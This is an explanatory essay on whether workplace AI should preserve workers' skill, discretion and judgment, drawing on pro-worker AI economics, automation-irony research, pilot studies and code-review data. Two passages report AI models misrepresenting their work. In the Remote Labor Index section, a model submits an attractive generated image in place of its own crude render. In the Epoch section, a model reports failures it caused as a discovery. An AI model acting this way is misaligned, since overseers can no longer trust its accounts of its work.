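# Should Workplace AI Be Built to Preserve Workers' Skill, Discretion and Judgment?

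## What skill, discretion and judgment mean at work, and who shapes a workplace AI

Workplace AI is software that does or guides part of the thinking in a job, such as diagnosing a fault, drafting a contract or writing a program. Most current systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, draw up plans and, increasingly, complete whole pieces of work. Employers usually judge such a system by its output. People disagree about whether employers and developers should also design and test it for its effect on what its users can do and how much they may decide.

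The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine three tools that an airline might buy for its aircraft mechanics. In the United States, the trade has vocational training and federal exams, and newcomers without a certificate work under a certified colleague until they have enough experience to take the exams. About 161,000 people held such jobs in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

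The Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and other sensors, and software that directs the wearer's hands. The wearer needs to know basic tools and follow directions, and the developers hope to eventually replace the wearer with a robot. The Assistant is for a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes from the aircraft bay. It asks further questions, recommends tests and procedures, completes the regulatory paperwork, and can generate practice cases, as a flight simulator does. Liftoff teaches mechanics who already know aircraft to service spacecraft, first on simulated repairs and later with live support in the field.

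All three tools have much the same purpose, making sure an aircraft is fit to fly, but they leave workers with very different jobs. An airline that uses the Automator has no reason to keep paying for training that the work no longer requires, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to fall even if the airline hires more people. The Assistant lets mechanics take on harder repairs, but it also lets juniors compete for work that used to go to their seniors. Liftoff opens up work that almost nobody does yet, so hardly anyone loses out. The tools are hypothetical, and so are the field trials in which the Assistant performs so well. The example can therefore show what would follow from each design, but it is not evidence of which one a real product would resemble.

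### Three words that come apart

Skill is what a person can do reliably without help. Without their tools, the wearer of the Automator hard hat cannot inspect an aircraft, but the Assistant's user still can, perhaps more slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues use "skill" slightly differently, to mean broad capabilities such as dexterity or analytical reasoning, and use "expertise" for know-how that belongs to one domain. They add that expertise commands good pay only if some valuable activity needs it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard learns the job in one to three days and earns around $40,000 a year, while the controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship and earns about $145,000. Expertise, then, is domain-specific skill that is both needed and scarce, so a machine can destroy expertise without reducing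 anyone's skill. When the Automator arrives, a veteran mechanic can still do everything he could do before, but there is no longer a reason to pay him for it.

Discretion is the authority and the practical room to decide how to do a task, including whether to reject a machine's advice. For example, a mechanic has the authority but very little practical room if she may overrule the Assistant but must write a justification each time and still meet the same turnaround target.

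Judgment is the ability to decide well where rules do not settle the matter. Older software handled only routine tasks, whose steps programmers could write down in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that most human work cannot be written down this way, and that AI which learns from examples can now do work of this kind. These systems therefore raise a question about workers' judgment that spreadsheets did not.

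A worker can have judgment without discretion, or the reverse, because judgment belongs to the person and discretion comes with the position. A certified mechanic whose employer requires her to carry out every recommendation has plenty of skill, and perhaps excellent judgment, but no discretion to use either. A night cleaner who decides the order and method of his own work has a good deal of discretion in a job that almost anyone could learn.

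Sociologists measure the two separately for this reason. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, a review of social science research on the subject, described an emerging agreement on two dimensions. One is substantive complexity, roughly how demanding and varied a job's tasks are. The other is autonomy-control, which is close to discretion as defined above, meaning the freedom to start and finish an action and to control its content, manner and speed. De Witte and Steijn (2000), in *Automation, Job content, and Underemployment*, applied both measures to a panel of 1,022 Dutch workers surveyed at the end of 1994. They found 403 people in jobs that scored high on both and 143 in jobs that scored low on both. But 238 had complex jobs with low autonomy, and 236 had simple jobs with high autonomy.

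In those counts, 63% of the workers in complex jobs had high autonomy, as did 62% of the workers in simple jobs. On this split, how demanding a job was had almost no relation to how much say its holder had. The split is crude, since "high" means only at or above the panel's average and the workers described their own jobs. Complexity is also a property of the job rather than of the person in it. Still, these numbers make it hard to assume that discretion simply comes with skilled work.

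More recent British figures show the same pattern. Using the 2024 Skills and Employment Survey, Davies, Felstead and colleagues reported in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that the skill jobs require has risen over the long term. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues used the same survey in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* and reported that task discretion, employees' ability to make decisions about their immediate tasks, had declined after 2012. According to the IPA, a British body that promotes employee involvement, managers and professionals lost about as much task discretion between 2017 and 2024 as the least skilled workers did. These findings show that a country can have more skilled jobs and less discretion in them at the same time, though they don't show that technology caused either trend.

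Over a working life, though, judgment depends partly on discretion, because people learn from making decisions. In an earlier study of four Dutch organisations, de Witte and Steijn found that employers demanded higher qualifications for automated jobs while standardised routines took away workers' chance to figure things out on the job. If a designer protects skill but ignores discretion, workers may also lose their judgment over the years.

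### What "deskilling" can mean

Acemoglu and colleagues write that the Automator's purpose is to de-skill the mechanic's job. The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a news article on AI and junior staff, applies "deskilling" to experts who stop practising and get worse. Using the same word for a change to a job and a decline in a person's ability causes a good deal of confusion.

Job deskilling happens when a job changes to require less skill, regardless of who holds it. The Automator is a pure case because the job requires less skill immediately, while a veteran who stays in it is at first as capable as before.

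Skill loss is a decline in a skill a person once had, usually through lack of practice. For example, a mechanic who has accepted the Assistant's diagnoses for five years might discover during an outage that he can no longer trace an electrical fault he used to find alone. Nobody would have noticed the loss from his job title, certificate or pay, because none of them changed.

A novice fails to acquire a skill when they complete the work with help but never become able to do it alone. Some writers call this never-skilling. For example, a junior programmer who hands every error message to an assistant may ship working code for a year without learning to debug. The Next Web also mentions "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns an AI's mistake as fact.

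Evidence for one of these kinds is not evidence for another. A survey of job content can detect job deskilling, but it will miss a mechanic whose skills have faded while the job stayed the same. An experiment on beginners who learn a new tool in an afternoon is evidence about how people acquire skill, but not about whether a surgeon with twenty years' practice would lose any. Even within a single kind, findings from one occupation often don't apply to another. The Next Web reports that the doctors who introduced "never-skilling" for medical trainees acknowledged that there is no direct evidence from medical training, and that they were reasoning from learning theory and early signals outside the clinic.

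Output figures are the least helpful evidence of whether workers are gaining skill. In the aircraft example, junior mechanics with the Assistant reach expert-level performance sooner, but the repaired aircraft looks the same whether or not they could do the work without it. Their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task once the AI is removed, would show whether they have learned the trade, but few employers have an everyday reason to measure it.

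### Developer, employer, worker

The developer is one of three parties that decide how an assistant affects the person using it. In training the model, the developer settles whether it explains its recommendations, whether it asks what the user thinks before answering, and whether it finishes the task when the user wanted a hint. Most developers build general-purpose models. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a panel discussion, such models do not fit the needs of electricians, teachers or plumbers, which depend heavily on context. At the same event, Acemoglu called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work on their own, "the enemy of pro-worker AI", because it draws attention away from tools that help people do their jobs.

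The employer buys the system, configures it and sets the targets around it, and these choices can matter more than anything in the model. If an airline bought the Assistant, staffed its hangars with as few certified mechanics as the rules allow and told everyone else to do whatever the screen recommended, it would have something close to an Automator. Employers do face pressure in that direction, and MIT Sloan observes that much of today's corporate adoption aims to do existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people. De Witte and Steijn describe an "organisational choice" school of thought, which holds that managers are free to introduce the same technology in quite different ways, but they also cite research from 1990 that found few managers using that freedom. If that is still true, a developer's default settings will matter more than the developer might suppose, because many customers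 will never change them.

Workers choose how to use the AI they are given. They can attempt a diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer, ask for its reasoning, or hand over the whole task. In the experiment on junior programmers that The Next Web describes, those who asked for explanations learned more than those who delegated. But employers limit this choice. Someone with a quota of repairs per shift will not spend ten minutes asking why, however good the assistant's explanations are, so it seems unfair to blame careless use entirely on the worker.

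### How capable workplace AI is in December 2026

Much of this question would have little practical importance if AI could already do most jobs alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI is to doing so for work done at a computer. It uses 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November it reached 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model. The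 same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

The index excludes physical work and projects that require dealing with a client, and it tests AI working alone rather than alongside someone. A system that fails on nearly six projects in ten can still save a professional a great deal of time, provided the professional has enough skill in the trade to tell which projects it failed. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge in place of human evaluators, the judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people had passed it on 6.25%. In one project, the same model had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

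Results from a single workplace are similar. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular tasks of their research organisation, Epoch AI. The best two met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff, and every output would still have needed rejection or revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none met the standard for an employee. By then Epoch had handed over one task to AI, making basic charts. Given the pace of progress over the past year, it would be rash to base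 a case for human skill on the particular things AI cannot do this winter.

### Four positions

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what developers and employers should do. Acemoglu and colleagues want "pro-worker AI", which makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five categories of technology and count only the kind that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Others argue that, for safety, people must keep the skills to supervise AI and to take over when a system fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle. A third group argues that employers owe workers discretion over their own work even where it adds nothing to output or safety. Opponents of all three positions think people should give up a skill wherever machines do the work better. They can cite the economist Joshua Gans, who doubts in *WTF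 is pro worker AI* that anyone should want expertise to rise in value, since universal schooling made reading less scarce and nobody calls that a harm to workers.

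## The case for AI that makes human expertise more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They define value as what the labor market will pay, and set aside any intrinsic or ethical worth a skill may have. They also accept that a technology can fail this test and still do a lot of good, for example by making something cheap that used to be expensive.

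The definition requires a tool both to expand people's capabilities and to make their expertise more valuable. A tool meets the first condition if people can do more with it than without it, but it can meet the second only if their expertise stays both needed and scarce. Plenty of tools meet only the first. Ride-hailing apps, for example, let almost any adult with a car, a phone and a driving licence do work that used to require detailed knowledge of a city's streets. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average across the economy. Passengers gained, and so did the new drivers, who evidently preferred driving to their other options. But Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, because the phone now provides the knowledge of the streets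 that experienced drivers used to be paid for.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories to predict which tools will have this effect. All five raise output per hour, but they affect the value of expertise and labor's share of income differently. Labor's share is the part of the value a business adds that goes to its workers as pay rather than to the owners of its machines and software.

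| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
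| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |

An electric wire stripper lets an electrician do the same job faster. Whether she earns more depends on prices. Suppose she wires ten offices a month at $400 each, and the new tool lets her wire twelve. If her competitors buy the same tool and the going rate drops to $300, her monthly revenue falls from $4,000 to $3,600. A better model of the electric stripper has the same uncertain effect, although economists call it capital-augmenting because it improves a machine already in use. Neither tool shifts any task from the electrician to a machine, so labor's share of income hardly changes.

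A robot that installs cable on its own takes over a task. Cheaper cabling may lead customers to order much more of it, but robots will do the extra work. The installers' knowledge of cabling will be worth little in their next job, and how much they lose depends on how hard that knowledge was to acquire. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them hours of typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to do the storytelling they were paid for.

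Expertise-leveling tools let one group of workers do what used to require another group's training. For example, a pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Before it existed, one person drew the blood, a laboratory technician analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can do the whole job in a moment and may earn more for it, while the others' skills become less scarce unless they move on to harder cases.

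Some technologies create work that nobody did before. Computer networks, fibre optics and lighting that responds to occupancy made the cabling in buildings far more extensive and complex, and electricians had to learn new skills to install it. Demand for their labor and the value of their expertise both rose. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

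"Unambiguously" is still a strong word for this last category. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because almost anyone could learn the work quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "more work" rather than "new work". That is reasonable, but it means a new task counts in full only if it needs scarce knowledge, which makes the category pro-worker partly by definition. The people who gain may also be different from those who lose. Since 1980, new kinds of work have appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which many of the factory and clerical workers displaced by machines were not qualified to enter.

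The framework is also stricter than earlier work by Autor, who co-wrote it. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) described the promise of AI as its potential to "extend expertise to a larger set of workers". This is expertise-leveling, which the 2026 framework marks as ambiguous.

### Fallible advisers and near-flawless replacements

Developers will build pro-worker tools only if AI works well in that role, regardless of what would be best for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues think it does, because of the way AI makes mistakes. AI can improvise when no rule covers a situation, so people cannot leave it unsupervised as they can traditional software. They argue that a tool that replaces a person must be nearly flawless, since nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that occasionally froze during a bypass. A tool that advises a person only has to leave them better off,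 as a stethoscope does for a doctor.

But the comparison with a stethoscope is too favorable to AI, because a stethoscope never gives a doctor a fluent but mistaken diagnosis. Advice from an AI helps only if the user can tell when to ignore it, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that some human-AI pairs do worse than the human or the AI alone. This kind of collaboration therefore depends on users who are already quite skilled.

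The other half of the argument is that AI is too unreliable to replace experts. In February 2026 they wrote that they doubted artificial general intelligence was close, though they could not rule it out. The November results from the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI suggest that they are still right about whole jobs, which employers could not safely hand over to AI without checking its work. But scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply within about a year, and the argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

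In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in July, Acemoglu said that models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024 but that usable applications had come more slowly, and that he would revise his modest productivity forecasts "but not radically". He still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years, according to Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), which includes a translation of his July essay. One reason is that a job combines many different tasks. An x-ray technician has about 30, from taking patient histories to organising archives of images, and in CuencaHighLife's *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers* Acemoglu calls the idea of agents as replacements for whole workers "a losing proposition".

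But an employer can cut staff without replacing any single worker completely. Jason Furman used to run the Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35 and advises the US president. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. The AI would help those ten and replace the other 25, even though it makes mistakes and nobody would trust it to work alone. His estimate is a personal judgment based on almost no data, and he reports that the reaction, including from former colleagues, was generally negative. But the reasoning holds even if the true number is twenty, because fewer experts can do the same work if checking the AI's output takes much less time than doing the work themselves.

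AI therefore doesn't have to be "nearly flawless" to replace workers. An employer will compare the cost of finding and fixing an AI's errors with the cost of paying people, who also make errors. Translation already seems to work this way. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of translators in the United States has fallen modestly, and they expect the most expert to keep high-stakes work such as diplomacy and books. This suggests that customers accept imperfect translation where mistakes do little harm. Their asymmetry holds best where errors do serious harm and are hard to spot, as in surgery or aircraft repair.

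### The patent examiners' search tool

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe tools already in use or in development, including one at the US Patent and Trademark Office. To decide whether an invention is new, patent examiners search for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that describe something similar. They used to search by exact conditions, such as an author's name or a year of issue, and could spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application.

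In 2021 the office began adding AI to its search software. It worked with Accenture Federal Services to develop a feature called More Like This, which takes a document an examiner finds relevant and returns others that share its concepts, even if they use different terms. The examiner can tell the software to give more weight to the novel part of an invention and less to the industry's standard vocabulary. Results come back in seconds rather than hours. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features.

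Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively conclude that the tool is pro-worker. Examiners' judgment becomes more valuable if they use the time they save for evaluation, especially for deeper comparisons that were not feasible before. But they acknowledge that if examiners only get through the same tasks more quickly, the tool may simply save labor without making anyone's expertise worth more. The same software could have either effect, depending on whether the office lets examiners keep the hours they save or expects more applications from each of them, and on how many applications inventors file. Acemoglu and colleagues give a usage rate but no figures for the quality of examinations, staffing or pay, so their conclusion is a prediction. They also lack wage data for an assistant that Schneider Electric built for its engineers and electricians, which reportedly halved the time engineers needed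 for maintenance reports.

Searching, which they class as a low-value supporting task, was also a skill. It may well have been tedious, but an examiner who read thousands of documents in her field presumably learned the field partly by reading them. A recruit who starts with More Like This will read fewer. Under their definition, this is not a loss as long as evaluating still pays well.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, uses the patent tool to argue that no technology is pro-worker in itself. Whether people keep their jobs depends on how much more of a product customers want once it gets cheaper. Fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks and makes each farmer more productive, but people don't eat much more when food is cheap, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job but helped teller employment, because banks opened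 more branches. Teller employment fell later, when customers began to bank on their phones, even though the iPhone wasn't designed to imitate a teller.

### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues believe the market supplies too little pro-worker AI, and they suggest nine ways in which governments could change that. Four use the state's position as a buyer and funder:

- Steer AI in health care and education, where the state already pays about 43% of American health spending and 92% of spending on schools.
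- Build AI expertise inside government, including a federal division that advises other agencies.
- Direct research grants towards AI that supports good decisions and learning. Federal spending on AI research was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024.
- Hold competitions with prizes, on the model of the US defence research agency DARPA, rather than ordering a product to a fixed specification.

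The other five change the rules for private companies and workers:

- Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software.
- Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI companies, so that start-ups have other options than selling to them.
- Give workers a voice in how employers use AI, through unions and other organisations, and update health and safety rules to cover untested systems and intrusive monitoring.
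- Strengthen people's ownership of their expertise, so that a company cannot freely train a model on its own staff's work and then dispense with them.
- Loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners or paralegals with good tools can take on work that law or custom reserves for doctors and lawyers.

Tadepalli finds the tax, antitrust and similar measures coherent but thinks they are really ways to distribute the gains from AI. He thinks purchasing, grants and prizes are unworkable because nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker without knowing how the economy will respond to it. Acemoglu said in Conversations with Tyler that he has never wanted a regulator to decide which AI counts as pro-worker and allow only that. A grant committee or prize jury would still have to decide what counts as pro-worker, though a mistake would matter much less.

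### Gans's objection

Gans argues that the definition contains a paradox. Expertise is a capability that few people have. A tool that expands workers' capabilities usually gives more people that capability, which makes it less scarce and so less valuable. As a teacher, Gans levels expertise in this way for a living, and he had always thought it obviously good. He argues that if Acemoglu and colleagues are right to call leveling ambiguous, they should also call universal schooling ambiguous, and he doubts that they believe it is.

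The best reply is that scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. Johnson told MIT Sloan that pro-worker AI means using AI in a way that "increases the demand for human expertise". More people can acquire a skill without lowering the wage it earns if demand for it grows at least as fast. For example, the title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 about 246,000 Americans held such jobs, with median pay of $113,000. It is therefore consistent to want a tool that both spreads a skill and raises the wage it earns, although such tools may be rare.

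Demand also helps in the case of education. Acemoglu wants far more education because he expects the economy to need "more and more human capital". "Ambiguous" means that some workers may lose when schooling spreads, as the people who once earned a premium for reading and writing presumably did, but it doesn't mean that schooling is a mistake.

Schools and leveling tools also differ in whether people keep the ability once the school or tool is gone, which matters more than price for preserving skill. A pupil can still read after the school has closed, but the medical technician cannot measure blood oxygen without the oximeter. A tool may let more people perform a task without giving them the skill to do it unaided, and the five categories do not distinguish this from teaching.

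Gans's objection still holds to the extent that no one can know in advance whether a tool will make expertise more valuable or let more people do the work of experts. Acemoglu and colleagues are developing an AI aid that would show teachers what each pupil finds difficult and suggest how to group the class. They hope it will make teachers more effective and perhaps lead schools to hire more of them. Gans answers that it might instead let more people teach well, which would be good for places short of teachers but would count as leveling. The same problem arises in another of their cases, in which a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. Those couriers then caught up with others in customer reviews and overtook them in performance. Acemoglu and colleagues call this pro-worker, and it is hard to disagree, but by their own table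 it should count as ambiguous because the chatbot let one group do what another already could.

In Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu described pro-worker AI as AI that "enables workers to do new or more sophisticated things", without mentioning price. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work fits that definition. This removes the paradox, but also any assurance about pay. A developer can at least test whether a product meets the definition before selling it, by comparing what workers can do with and without it. But such a trial can't show what their expertise will be worth once every competitor has the same tool.

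Neither version protects discretion. Acemoglu and colleagues don't include autonomy in their definition, though they plainly care about it. They prefer an assistant for cleaners that supports autonomy to an Amazon app for drivers, even though they think the two use much the same technology. Suppose More Like This made examiners' judgment so valuable that the patent office raised their pay. Suppose the office then required every examiner to work through the software's first twenty results in order and to justify in writing any search of her own. Her expertise would be worth more, but she would have less say in how to use it.

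## The case for keeping the skills needed to supervise AI

Acemoglu and colleagues would protect a skill for as long as the labor market pays for it. Other writers want employers to maintain certain skills even if they add nothing on an ordinary day, because somebody will need them when an automated system fails. This argument goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes what happens to the operators who keep temperatures, flows and pressures on target in process plants once computers take over the controls.

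### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who regards the operator as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over from it. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and build this knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens. An operator who takes over also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran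 plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand, which hid the problem of lost skills for a while. Bainbridge reported a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never acquire. The first supervisors also stood to lose those skills themselves.

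Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" for a more basic reason. The employer installed the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

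She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Her paper contains few measurements, and none of how quickly skills fade, but better evidence came later from aviation.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects human expertise, calls aviation the "best-established template" for this kind of skill loss. It relies on *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a study of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Each pilot spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. The researchers varied which automatic systems the pilots could use, scored their errors, and asked them roughly every two minutes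 whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left their course on one of 48 assignments and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 48. With the autopilot on, they never left their course and missed an altitude by that much once. The difference was not statistically significant.

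Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg of the route automatically, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method but no longer practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune the beacons, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

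The pilots also struggled to diagnose faults. Without telling them, Casner and colleagues disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made an altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

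Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suspect that people who follow along with the automation keep their skills better. Sixteen pilots are a weak basis for that idea, and a wandering mind could cause errors during the test without any loss of skill. The experiment also had no comparison group and no earlier scores, so it relies on the pilots' own accounts of what they could once do. The contrast between hand skills and thinking skills is more convincing because it compares the same pilots on both. It also agrees with a 1971 experiment that trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying.

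The false-airspeed test resembles the situation faced by the crew of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA also found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. This suggests that the crash, often cited as a case of skill loss, had at least as much to do with skills the copilots never acquired.

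### Does manual-flying practice work?

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). The FAA therefore had no good way to know whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had helped.

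Some indirect evidence suggests that regular practice would preserve these skills. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flying experience did, though this may be because pilots who enjoy hand-flying both practise more and fly better. A larger problem is that this result concerns the kind of skill that the pilots in Casner's study had mostly kept. The closest evidence on the skills they had lost is discouraging. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures in that study no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

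Regulators require regular practice in some jobs. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, but could meet this rule for years without once navigating unaided. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must do more, working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, passing an annual operating test, and practising specified emergencies every year. An operator who falls short on shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.

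### How supervising can prevent learning

A supervisor also needs to know when to overrule the machine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically that people may not learn this from their experience of how often the machine turns out to be right.

De Véricourt and Gurkan give the example of a doctor who uses a machine's recommendation to help decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, but if the doctor decides against one, she has no result to compare with the recommendation. She therefore revises her opinion of the machine only from the cases in which she performs a biopsy. They call this verification bias.

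Suppose that ten patients in a thousand have cancer. A good machine flags nine of them, plus 99 of the 990 healthy patients. A poorer machine would flag eight, plus 198 healthy patients. A doctor who follows the good machine performs 108 biopsies and sees 99 false alarms. The machine's main advantage is that it flags fewer healthy patients, but she doesn't see this because the patients it Correctly leaves unflagged aren't biopsied. The poorer machine is twice as likely to flag a healthy patient, and the good one is only slightly more likely to flag a patient with cancer, so the many false alarms she sees lower her confidence in the machine even though it is the better one.

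Eventually the doctor goes back to biopsying the patients she herself suspects, whatever the machine recommends. She then also sees cases in which it correctly advised against a biopsy, and her confidence in it recovers until she starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rare enough, a doctor whose machine is better than she is will alternate forever between following it and relying on her own judgment. If the machine is worse than she is and the disease is common enough, she may become permanently convinced that it is better.

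The doctor in this example is idealised. A real doctor might notice that the good machine orders far fewer biopsies, and a hospital could follow up the patients the machine sends home. But plenty of supervised work has the same gap in feedback. A bank that rejects a loan on a machine's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

An AI assistant that is nearly always right creates a different obstacle, because people can sensibly copy its answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts that people may learn less about judging for themselves from such an assistant than from one they know makes mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. The prediction is theoretical, but it fits Bainbridge's remark that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent".

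### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Software engineers are in a similar position to Bainbridge's operators. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), an economic model of workers who step in when AI fails, reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, which engineers then approve. If aviation is a guide, automating this work is worrying, because programmers have no hand skills to fall back on, and reviewing code consists almost entirely of keeping track of a complicated system and working out why it goes wrong. In a trial with programmers learning a new library, those who relied on AI were worse at debugging unaided.

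The most detailed account of the change, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. Ten months later, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of AI, and cannot say how much of the rest AI caused.

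Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company greatly reduced human checking and no obvious problems followed, which is the best evidence so far against Bainbridge's worry in software.

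He and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Reverts are a short-term measure that misses incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change. The AI tools were in use throughout, so the figures don't measure how well the engineers perform without them. The study did not test whether engineers could find a serious fault in code they had approved without comment once the automated reviewers were switched off.

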